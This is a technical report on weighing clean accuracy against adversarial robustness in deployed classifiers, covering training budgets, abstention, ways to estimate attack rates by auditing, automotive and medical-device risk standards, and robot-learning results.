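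The same β can also give different results in different software. At a nominal weight of 0.2, Zhang and colleagues measured 37.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Hou and Liu measured 3.3%. In Hou and Liu's experiment, reducing β was also a poor way to recover clean accuracy. TRADES at 0.2 had 91.5% clean accuracy, while plain adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 had nearly the same clean accuracy (91.1%) and much higher robust accuracy (28.7%) under the same PGD test. This is a good reason to vary both the perturbation budget and β in the grid.

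The range for β should include values that turn out to be too high. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) varied a similar regularization weight and found that robust accuracy rose until the weight reached a moderate value, then fell.

### Setting the test budget from the attacker's means

The test budget should reflect what attackers can change and what they would risk or spend to change it. The customary 8/255 is convenient for comparing image classifiers, but it poorly describes what a spammer can do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, studied a detector of spam links on Twitter that uses 25 features of the account and of the chain of redirects behind each link. A spammer can easily add hashtags, but posting far more tweets makes the account conspicuous. Spreading the landing pages over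 more servers is expensive because the spammer has to rent hosts that tolerate abuse.

Chen and colleagues graded the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. They then gave each feature a separate budget in each direction, so that an attacker can move feature j anywhere in the interval

[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ]

where lⱼ and hⱼ are larger for cheaper changes. Their classifier combines many decision trees, which divide examples by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. For each possible threshold, the training algorithm finds the examples that an attacker could push across it. It assigns each of these to whichever side makes the split worse, and then chooses the threshold that still separates the classes best.

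One such model allowed changes of 9% of a feature's range where they were cheapest, 6% at low cost and 3% at medium or high cost. It had 97.8% accuracy and flagged 2.7% of harmless links as spam. A model with a uniform budget of 3% had 96.6% accuracy, flagged 5.5% of harmless links, and was cheaper to evade on all four of the paper's measures of attack cost. The uniform model was trained with an older algorithm, so the budgets may not explain all of the improvement. A larger budget can lower accuracy without improving robustness. Budgets of 30%, 20% and 10%, nearly the same proportions as in the first model, lowered accuracy to 92.3%, raised false alarms to 12.2% and roughly halved the cost of evasion.

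These figures measure the cost of the cheapest successful attack, but the cost rule uses an error rate. To get one, an organisation has to estimate how much attackers will spend on an input and count the inputs they could disguise for that amount. Attackers spend different amounts, so the value of a should be averaged over the budgets they are likely to have.

The test budget also has an upper limit, because a large enough change alters the input's true class. Chen and colleagues mention a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. An attacker could evade it by removing the mining function, but the detector would then be right to call the site harmless. Training it to keep calling such a site malicious would teach it a false label.

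Images have a similar limit, but it is harder to find. Chen and colleagues note that changes above 0.3 on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, are visible, and that resisting them greatly reduces accuracy. Visible attacks can matter, because a person can often still read the digit and many systems have nobody looking at the images. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than always giving the most common answer. The largest useful budget is somewhere below 0.5, where people begin to disagree about the label. An organisation can find it by showing attacked images to human labellers and excluding budgets at which they often change their answer.

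### Setting the training budget

Once the test budget is fixed, a sensible starting point is to train with the same budget. In *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026) tested networks on handwritten digits with attacks of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. They found that a training budget equal to the attack's, or slightly larger, gave the most robust network. When the attacker had full access to the network and a budget of 0.20, networks trained at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 had robust accuracies of 87.4%, 88.6% and 88.5%.

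The differences are small, and every attack was one-step, which is easier to resist than PGD. Against an attack of 0.25, the larger training budget did slightly worse than the equal one when the attacker had full access to the network, and slightly better when the attacker prepared the images on the original, undefended network. Hou and Liu's networks mostly fit the pattern, except for ResNet-50 in the gesture task. Its robust accuracy against an attack of 8 was 77.0% when trained at ε = 4 and 60.7% when trained at 8, probably because the network couldn't learn the harder task from fewer than 2,000 images. Matching the training budget to the attack seems to work when the network and the data are sufficient for that budget, and otherwise a smaller budget can reduce errors on both clean and attacked images.

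Matching is also a rule for maximising robustness, which is not the organisation's goal. For the digits, raising the training budget from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered clean accuracy by 0.26 points and raised accuracy against the 0.20 attack by 1.21 points. With equal costs, this trade is worthwhile only when p is above 17.7%, and with k = 10, only when p is above 2.1%. The grid should run from zero to slightly above the test budget, and the choice within it should depend on p and k.

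### Probabilistic robustness

All the robust accuracies so far count an input as an error if the attack finds even one allowed change that makes the model misclassify it. Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement. It requires the model to be right on all but a fraction ρ of the allowed changes, drawn at random. Any model that meets the worst-case requirement also meets this one, so the best model under the weaker requirement is at least as accurate on unaltered inputs, and often more accurate.

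The gap between the two requirements is large when inputs have many values. The worst change moves the output of a linear unit with n inputs by εmn, but random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the worst change moves the output about 55 times as far. A network can therefore withstand nearly all random changes and still fail whenever someone uses the gradient to choose the change.

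This makes probabilistic robustness a good measure for sensor noise and other accidents, but a poor substitute for a against a capable attacker. It is more informative about attackers who can only guess. If each random change succeeds with probability ρ, at least one of q independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^q

With ρ at 0.1%, an attacker who guesses has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Limiting the number of attempts therefore reduces the error that this attacker can cause. An attacker who learns from each answer needs fewer attempts, so the formula underestimates the risk from anyone more skilled than a guesser.

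### One model for many threat levels

Training a grid of separate networks takes a lot of compute and has to be repeated for each new architecture. In September 2026, Hou and Liu proposed a single network, the Threat Conditional Network, that takes the perturbation budget ε as an additional input. A small module turns ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features. It adds 4.6% to the number of parameters and almost nothing to the running time. During training, ε varies at random between zero and 8/255 so the network learns to respond to each level.

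Hou and Liu's main comparison lists 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The comparison sets the network's ε to the true size of the attack on each test, so an operator could get both figures only by knowing which images were attacked, and could then reject those images instead. With ε fixed at 0, the network has 93.85% clean and 11.68% robust accuracy; at 1/255 it has 92.86% and 22.16%, and at 8/255 it has 87.44% and 45.16%. These pairs are the operating points to enter in the cost rule. With equal costs, moving from 1/255 to 8/255 lowers the expected cost when p is above 19.1%.

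Under PGD, the network set to 8/255 has higher clean and robust accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-18 trained at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy falls to 25.28%, and a ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 is better on both measures, with 88.51% clean and 26.78% robust accuracy. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the separately trained ones under every attack they tried, but their AutoAttack results contradict this at the larger budgets. An operator can change their network's setting without retraining, but the separately trained networks are still worth including in the grid for strong attacks.

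The share of unaltered images in training is a further setting. The cost rule suggests a first value for it, because

e + w·b = (1 − w)·e + w·a

An organisation could therefore make attacked images a fraction w of the training examples. This makes more sense than setting β to w, because the same loss applies to attacked and unaltered images. But the loss still isn't a count of errors, and experiments don't always show the expected trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Hou and Liu raised the share of unaltered images from 20% to 50% on a wide network, clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.9% and robust accuracy fell from 48.3% to 43.7%, as expected. On ResNet-18, however, both accuracies were higher with a 43% share than with 20% or 50%, so it makes sense to search over the share along with ε and β.

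### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can also abstain and pass the input to a person or a slower system. Laidlaw and Feizi count abstaining on an unaltered input as a natural error and abstaining on an attacked input as a success. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved for two classes that, with the decision boundary fixed, enlarging the region where the classifier abstains raises natural error and lowers adversarial error for any choice of region. They also consider choosing the region that minimises adversarial error while keeping natural error below a fixed limit.

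The simplest such region contains every input within a distance γ of the decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi applied this to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Without abstention, the network had 22.9% natural error and 50.9% adversarial error. With γ at 4/255, it gave wrong answers on 7.0% of unaltered images and abstained on another 30.1%, while adversarial error fell to 29.2%. Changing γ requires no retraining, but classifying each input requires running an attack to find how near the boundary is. Their own method avoids this by training the network to treat "abstain" as an additional class.

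Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Let r be the cost of one abstention, in units of one natural error. If the classifier gives wrong answers on a share u of unaltered inputs and abstains on a share s of them, and abstains on a share t of attacked inputs, the expected cost per input is

(1 − p)·(u + r·s) + p·(k·a + r·t)

Laidlaw and Feizi's scheme corresponds to r = 1 on unaltered inputs and r = 0 on attacked ones. In practice, r may be much lower than 1 where a person can quickly check the input, or higher where a delay is dangerous. One of their trained classifiers abstained on 30.0% of unaltered images and was wrong on 1.8%. Even if there are no attackers, its expected loss is lower than that of the adversarially trained network without abstention when r is below 0.70. But if there are no attackers, the better comparison is with an ordinary network, such as the one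 on RobustBench with 5.22% natural error, and the abstaining classifier has a lower expected loss than that network only when r is below 0.11.

Abstention also works only if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong, which adversarial training doesn't guarantee. Sournac and colleagues compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that higher robust accuracy didn't reliably make a network's mistakes easier to screen out. Under AutoAttack, three strong existing methods could answer only 18% to 26% of images while keeping errors to 5% of the answers given. A bank that relied on such a classifier would have to send about three quarters or more of attacked inputs to its staff, and an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by submitting enough of them. The term p·r·t represents the cost of these reviews, which Laidlaw and Feizi's scheme sets to zero.

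## Estimating how often attackers are present

The break-even rates calculated so far help only an organisation that has some idea of p. Engineers can measure e and a on test data, but p depends on attackers outside the organisation who want to avoid detection. Most published figures that look like attack rates measure something else.

### Three quantities that are easily confused

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will attack its classifier in the coming year, and that an attack campaign would alter 1% of the year's inputs. The expected value of p is then 0.2%. Expected cost is linear in p, so the cost rule should use this average. A manager who entered 20% instead would choose the adversarially trained network from 2023, which breaks even with the ordinary one at 3.4% when k = 1. At 0.2%, the ordinary network has the lower expected cost, even when k = 10 lowers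 the break-even rate to 0.35%.

Only inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake count towards p, so p also differs from the share of malicious inputs. For example, every phishing page is malicious because it imitates a company's website to steal passwords, but many criminals who make these pages do nothing to mislead a detector. If the detector misses one of their pages, that is a natural error.

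The cost rule also depends on h, the share of attacks that use the method the model was hardened against. If both models do equally badly on all other attacks, Δa shrinks to h·Δa and the break-even rate becomes

p* = Δe / (Δe + k·h·Δa)

For the 2023 network with k = 1, p* is 3.4% if every attacker uses the benchmark attack, 26% if one in ten does, and 78% if one in a hundred does. A tenfold drop in h has the same effect as a tenfold drop in k. An organisation that knows p exactly can therefore still choose the wrong model if it has no idea which attacks its attackers use.

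### Evasion in a commercial phishing detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evasion attacks outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

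Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the records of a security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers that check web pages for signs such as company logos and login forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain ones to human analysts. The researchers limited their search to the 40 domains that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and flagged 9,174 as uncertain.

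Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of the flagged pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped when they had found 100, after 4,600 screenshots. The pages they rejected were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and many used more than one. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other content on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13, used a different logo on 12 and stretched the logo on 11. Less common tricks included patterned backgrounds and misspelled login prompts, such as "Passwrd". Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

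Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone computed a gradient to make these pages. They add that they can't be certain without asking the attacker, because they can't tell from a finished page how it was made.

Blurring or cropping a logo can change pixels by far more than eight brightness steps, so adversarial training at 8/255 gives no assurance against it. If the 100 pages were typical of all evasion attempts, h would be close to zero for a detector trained this way. But the researchers chose the pages by eye, and a small gradient-based change can be nearly invisible, so they could easily have passed over such a page as an ordinary difficult case. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common among the pages that confuse this detector, but weaker evidence that gradient-based attacks are absent.

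The effort that adversarial attacks require also suggests that they are uncommon. Konstantin Berlin, who led AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a public discussion that computing the change to an input takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

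The more recent *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) repeats the view that gradients may play little part in practical attacks. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

Documented cases are also a poor guide to frequency. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes four from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. In three, security researchers found or demonstrated a weakness. Only the fourth, in China in 2018, involved criminals. They used a deepfake app to animate photographs of real people, fed the results into a face-recognition check through a modified phone, and issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. Nothing in the case suggests that they used small, calculated pixel changes, so this case too would lower h.

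### Why 100 in 4,600 is not p

Dividing 100 by 4,600 gives an attack rate of 2.2% among the pages that analysts reviewed, which were only those the detector was unsure about. This rate leaves out attacks that worked perfectly, because the detector confidently accepted those pages, and attacks that failed completely, because it confidently blocked them. The cost rule needs a rate that includes both groups.

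The 2.2% figure also leaves out most of the ordinary traffic. If the unread half of the flagged pages resembled the half that was read, the 9,174 pages contained about 200 evasions. That would be 0.07% of 300,000 inputs or 0.02% of 900,000, which are about 30 and 100 times smaller than 2.2%. If all 100 pages were real evasions, these are rough minimums for p. The study gives no maximum, because nobody checked the pages on which the detector was confident.

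An organisation should also count attacks among the inputs that its classifier receives, since earlier defences may have already removed many of them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for accounts that behave like spammers. Only the last examines the content, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. Spammers caught by the first three layers never reach it, so the share of spam arriving at the site could greatly overstate p at the content classifier.

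### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with AI in companies. They asked whether the respondents had ever seen anyone get around an AI system, and 24 of them (17.3%) said yes. Asked to describe what had happened, the 24 gave these answers:

| What the respondent described | Respondents | Share of all 139 |
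|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.1% |
| Tampering with training data | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other attack not aimed at machine learning | 4 | 2.8% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Only one of the three evasion reports from the 139 people was a fairly clear case of deliberate evasion. It concerned job applicants who flooded a recruitment system to learn what worked. The other two concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

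These percentages are shares of people, so they relate to the chance that anyone attacks and give almost no information about p. A respondent whose system is attacked once in ten years counts the same as one whose system is attacked a thousand times a day. The question also had no time limit, so the answers can't be turned into an annual rate. Even as a share of people, 2.1% is imprecise, because the usual 95% interval for three cases in 139 runs from about 0.4% to 6%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and online groups. The true share would also be higher if some respondents were attacked without noticing.

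In the same survey, 17.2% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems within the next twelve months was likely or very likely, and 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Most respondents had never seen an attack, so these forecasts are closer to informed opinion than to data.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey, which asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders would be able to do. To compute exact gradients, an attacker needs to obtain the model and submit inputs to it. Outsiders could do both in only 4.1% of cases. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs but couldn't obtain the model.

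Limits on queries reduce the opportunity further. Most of the published attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared for this second situation need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Of all respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and only about 24% allowed at least 1,000. The rest either set a limit between 100 and 1,000 or didn't answer.

*FRAME* (2025), by contrast, found that about 55% of the published computer-vision and speech attacks in its catalogue assume full knowledge of the model. Researchers have good reason to study this case, because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should withstand weaker ones too. But the catalogue is a sample of what researchers found interesting. Someone who used it to estimate h would assume more than ten times as much access as the practitioners reported.

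The 4.1% describes the opportunity for attacks, not how often they happen. It could also be too low, because Grosse and colleagues relied on what practitioners knew about their own systems, and attackers may have routes that practitioners don't know about. The survey also asked how easily an attack could be detected, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were unusable, so it can't show how many attacks go unnoticed. The survey responses date from 2023, and companies may have changed how much access they allow since then.

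### Bounding p with a random audit

An organisation with a classifier in use can do better than borrow figures from elsewhere. It can draw inputs at random from everything the classifier receives and have people check each one for signs of an attack. If the attack rate is p, the chance that n random inputs contain no attack is (1 − p)^n. Suppose the auditors find none. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

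(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, so if an audit of 3,000 inputs finds no attacks, p is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Finding one attack would raise the bound to 0.16%, and finding three would raise it to 0.26%.

The organisation only needs to know whether p is above or below p*. The table shows how many inputs the organisation would have to audit, without finding an attack, to show that p is below the 2023 network's break-even rate.

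| Cost ratio k | Break-even rate p* | Inputs to audit if auditors recognise every attack | Inputs to audit if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 88 | 180 |
| 10 | 0.35% | 860 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 0.035% | 8,600 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035% | 86,000 | 170,000 |

The necessary audit grows in proportion to k. A photo-sorting service, where k is low, can finish its audit in an afternoon. At a minute per input, an organisation with k = 1,000 would need more than 1,400 hours, even with perfect auditors. It is therefore hardest to show that attacks are rare enough to ignore in the organisations where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

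The last column matters because auditors miss some attacks. If they recognise a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n·s). In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that caught 47% of the images altered by one attack but couldn't tell images altered by another from untouched ones. If s is 47%, finding no attacks in an audit of 3,000 inputs puts p below 0.21%. The audit gives no bound for an attack that the auditors never recognise. An organisation can estimate s by secretly adding attacked inputs to the sample and counting how many the auditors find, but the estimate covers only the kinds of attack it added.

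A cruder bound doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Every successful attack is a mistake by the classifier, so if auditors can work out the correct label for each input, the share of inputs the classifier got wrong is an upper limit on the share that were successfully attacked. If they find 15 mistakes in 3,000 inputs, successful attacks make up less than 0.77% of inputs, at 95% confidence. The bound is tight only for accurate classifiers. A classifier with a natural error of 5% would make about 150 mistakes in 3,000 inputs even without attackers, and the bound would be nearly 6%.

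Auditors can also concentrate their sampling on the inputs they have little information about. If the phishing detector analysed 300,000 inputs in the month, the possible evasions among the flagged pages come to about 0.07% of the total. If auditors checked 3,000 random pages from those on which the detector was confident and found no evasion, such pages could add at most about 0.1%. The attack rate for the month would then be below roughly 0.17%, apart from attacks that the auditors couldn't detect. This figure is far more useful than 2.2%, and auditors would need to read fewer extra screenshots to get it than the researchers had already read.

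Attacks often come in campaigns, so a year without attacks can be weak evidence about the next. Suppose an organisation has audited thousands of inputs a month for a year and found no attacks. It knows that p was very low that year, but has only twelve observations of whether a campaign starts in a given month. If months are alike and independent, the same formula with n = 12 gives an upper bound of 22% on the monthly chance of a campaign. If a campaign would alter 5% of a month's inputs, the expected p could be as high as 1.1%, even though the audit put that year's p far below 0.1%. Auditing more inputs each month wouldn't lower this bound. The organisation would need a longer record, or records from similar organisations. A record can also become out of date when the organisation changes its model, because attackers may change their behaviour in response.

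### Feasibility ratings for road vehicles

Some industries leave attack rates out of their risk assessments. The main example is the international standard for cybersecurity in cars, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It defines risk using an attack's impact and feasibility (how easily someone could carry it out), without including its probability.

As Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain, the assessment works as follows:

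1. List what is worth protecting, such as the messages that control the brakes, and the harm that would follow from a compromise.
2. Rate the impact of that harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
3. Trace the sequences of steps by which an attacker could cause it.
4. Rate the feasibility of each sequence as very low, low, medium or high. If there are several sequences, use the most feasible one.
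5. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

The standard offers three ways to rate feasibility. One looks only at how close the attacker has to get, so that an attack over the internet rates higher than one that requires touching the car. Another borrows a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws, which multiplies scores for the attacker's distance, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part. The most detailed method adds up points for the effort required. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list the points used by EVITA, an earlier project on vehicle security:

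| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for six months, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient attacker, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Access | 0 if unlimited, 1 for up to a day and ten targets, 4 for up to a month and 100 targets, 10 for more |
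| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several custom-made items |

A total of 9 or less means the attack is highly feasible, and a total of 25 or more puts it in the least feasible group.

The method can also be applied to classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors. Entrants could submit as many pages as they liked and saw the phishing probability each detector assigned. Four teams got every page past every detector, including one person working alone who needed 12 days. That person's attack scores 4 points for time, 3 for expertise if the person was proficient, and 0 for the other factors. The total of 7 falls in the most feasible group. The winning team, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, took 42 days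 and would score 16 if rated as experts, which is two groups lower. They were slower partly because they waited to see how others did and limited their queries. Since the standard uses the easiest route, the right score is 7.

None of the five factors measures how many people want to carry out the attack, so the total would still be 7 if only one criminal in the world wanted to try. Similarly, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows how to evade a detector in actual use, but not how often anyone does it.

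Low feasibility is more informative. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows at least part of the access log. A week's log had about 82,500 entries on average, so 30% of it would be about 24,750 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140 of them. Getting the model would probably require help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector anyway. Under EVITA's rules, an attack that requires several steps is only as feasible as its hardest step, so this one would rate very low, which is a good reason to expect few such attacks even without data on their frequency.

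Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, cite research showing that the three rating methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. For example, an attack on an online classifier over the internet gets the top rating for distance, even if it requires secret details of the model that would add 11 points under EVITA. Costantino and colleagues also object that the standard sets no thresholds for action. Two companies can give the same part the same risk value, and one may fix the problem while the other accepts it.

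People also tend to read the ratings as probabilities. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe risk as a combination of impact and the "likelihood" of the attack path, although the standard's definition refers only to feasibility. A company that made the same mistake with a classifier might convert a "high" rating into a large p and make the classifier robust to an attack that nobody attempts.

The 2021 text is still current. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on a second edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years. A companion document, ISO/SAE 8475, is meant to add guidance on assurance levels and a new concept, Targeted Attack Feasibility. Assurance levels set how thorough the security work must be. HORIBA MIRA (2026), a vehicle engineering company, expected ISO/SAE 8475 to be published in the first quarter of 2026, but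 DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) still listed it as a draft in July.

### Exploitability of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further and rejects probabilities for this purpose. In its current guidance for manufacturers seeking device approval, dated February 2026, FDA argues that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, because security failures can be intentional and are hard to predict. It recommends that manufacturers instead assess exploitability, which is how easily an attacker could use a weakness.

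Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a more moderate rating that will hold for the device's whole life. FDA expects exploitability to rise over that life. If a hired tester managed to exploit a weakness, real attackers will probably find it easier to exploit over time. Manufacturers should remove any weakness that appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws already under attack.

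These are recommendations, not binding rules, although US law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit cybersecurity information. FDA also contrasts security risk with the risk of accidental harm, which manufacturers assess under a different standard, ISO 14971, normally by estimating probabilities. FDA wants both assessments, done separately but linked, so that a control for one kind of risk doesn't create a new risk of the other kind.

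### Can anyone estimate the likelihood of attack?

FDA's argument is strongest for the chance that anyone attacks at all. A maker of heart monitors may have no record of attacks on its products, but that would be weak evidence of future safety if one group could decide to start tomorrow. The right reference class is also unclear, because the maker would get very different rates from attacks on heart monitors, on hospital equipment and on connected devices in general. Raff and colleagues assigned likelihoods to different kinds of attacker, but they had to rely on judgement.

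The argument is much weaker for systems that attackers target every day. Banks and email providers receive enough inputs from phishers and spammers to count them, and last month's rate is a reasonable first guess for next month's. They can therefore estimate p by sampling, much as they estimate the natural error, although p is harder to estimate because some attacks are hidden and attackers adapt.

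Leaving out the probability of attack also works better for some controls than for others. Encrypting a device's messages or closing an unused connection helps protect the device from attackers and seldom harms a patient, so assuming the worst case may have little downside beyond the expense. But robust training usually adds natural errors. If a hospital replaced an ordinary image classifier with a robust one and lost 2.34 points of clean accuracy, as the 2023 network does, the new classifier would misread 234 more of every 10,000 unaltered scans. Those errors would occur whether or not an attacker appeared, so they belong in the safety assessment, and FDA's advice about controls that create new risks would apply to them.

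A manufacturer that declines to estimate the attack rate p still takes a position on it by choosing a classifier. It acts as if p were above p* if it chooses the robust classifier, and below p* if it keeps the ordinary one. With k = 100, for example, the 2023 network has the lower expected cost only if attackers alter more than about one scan in 2,900. Engineers, doctors and security staff can at least discuss whether that is plausible, which is harder with a rating of "medium".

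A range for p avoids most of the problem with a single value. FDA could fairly object that any single number they agree on would be a guess, and that a precise guess can be more misleading than an honest category. Feasibility and exploitability ratings can help set the range, mainly by lowering the upper end when an attack would need access or knowledge that outsiders can't get. An audit can lower the upper end further, and known attacks on similar systems can raise the lower end. If the whole range lies on one side of p*, the choice between the two models is clear without a more exact estimate. If p* falls inside the range, the organisation has to choose without knowing which model has the lower expected cost.

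## What natural errors and adversarial errors cost

The break-even rates so far were calculated as if the organisation already knew the cost ratio k. This ratio is usually easier to investigate than the attack rate, because an organisation can study the consequences of a mistake without waiting for an attacker to cause one.

### One million inputs

Suppose a company replaces RobustBench's ordinary network with the adversarially trained one from 2023, which has a natural error 2.34 points higher and an adversarial error 67.31 points lower. Over one million inputs, the difference comes to:

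| Attack rate p | Extra natural errors | Adversarial errors avoided | k at which the two balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,200 | 6,730 | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 23,400 | 673 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 23,400 | 67 | 350 |

The number of extra natural errors hardly changes with p, because nearly all inputs are unaltered in every row. At one attack per thousand inputs, the company accepts 35 more natural errors for each successful attack it prevents. That is worthwhile if a natural error puts a photo in the wrong album and a successful attack empties a bank account, but not if either one sends a car off the road.

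The count also gives all ordinary mistakes equal weight, although many do no harm and a few do a lot. Strictly, k should be based on the harm from the mistakes that robust training adds, which may differ from the harm from those the model already made. These differences are easier to see in robots, because researchers can count crashes and failed tasks as well as wrong labels.

### How lost accuracy changes a robot's behaviour

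In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises the person's gestures in camera images and switches following on and off. Another, the follow network, maps a lidar scan (541 distances measured by laser) to one of seven motor commands. The researchers ran every version of each network through seven standard scenarios.

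They trained the gesture network at budgets of 0, 1 and 2 brightness steps, and its accuracy on unaltered validation images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%. In the scenarios, the three versions made 2, 2 and 18 mistakes that wrongly switched the robot's mode. The first 5.6-point drop in accuracy had no visible effect on these mistakes, but the next drop of 20.9 points came with 16 more. Some wrong labels are harmless, since misreading a gesture as "enable" changes nothing if the robot is already following. The counts are too small to show that the first two networks are equally good, but the third is clearly worse.

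For the follow network, the researchers used a stricter method that they call safety-domain training. They defined 240 sets of lidar scans in which something is directly in front of the robot, and trained the network to minimise

average loss on the training data + λ · average over the sets of the worst loss within each set

The worst loss is hard to find exactly, so the method calculates an upper bound on it. If the bound is low enough, the network provably never outputs "drive forward" for any scan in the sets. This method is called certified training, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for attacks.

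| Safety level | Scans on which the robot must not drive forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No requirement | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring rays show an object within 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray shows an object within 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | As level 2, but the other rays may reach 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

A 7.9-point loss made this network fail two scenarios, partly because of how its errors cluster. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues distinguish transient errors, which are isolated wrong answers surrounded by right ones, from conditional errors, which fill a whole region of inputs, and systematic errors, which affect every input. The gesture network's mistakes at the largest budget were spread over all seven scenarios, which suggests transient errors. The follow network's failures at levels 1 and 2 all happened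 while it was driving forward, near the edge of the forbidden region. Both versions failed in the narrow hallway and around the boxes. Trying again is unlikely to help a robot with a conditional error. A transient error may disappear in the next camera frame, though even one wrong frame can switch the robot on and leave it on.

The paper also has a theorem that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. It shows that the expected loss is no higher inside the safety sets than outside them. The robot's failures are better evidence of this tendency, because the theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that training pushes the worst loss inside the sets below the average loss on the training data, and it involves no comparison with an ordinarily trained network.

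The ordinary follow network completed every scenario, but the researchers found a scan on which it chose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks are immune to this error. The operator is choosing between a robot that fails in hallways and one that somebody could steer into an obstacle. If we suppose that every attack makes the ordinary robot fail and that attacks add no failures to the level 1 robot, then Δe is 2/7 and Δa is 5/7. This makes p* 29% if the two failures are equally bad and 0.4% if a collision is a hundred times worse than getting stuck. Seven scenarios give only a rough estimate, but p* clearly depends on k.

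### Driving and lidar in the 2022 study

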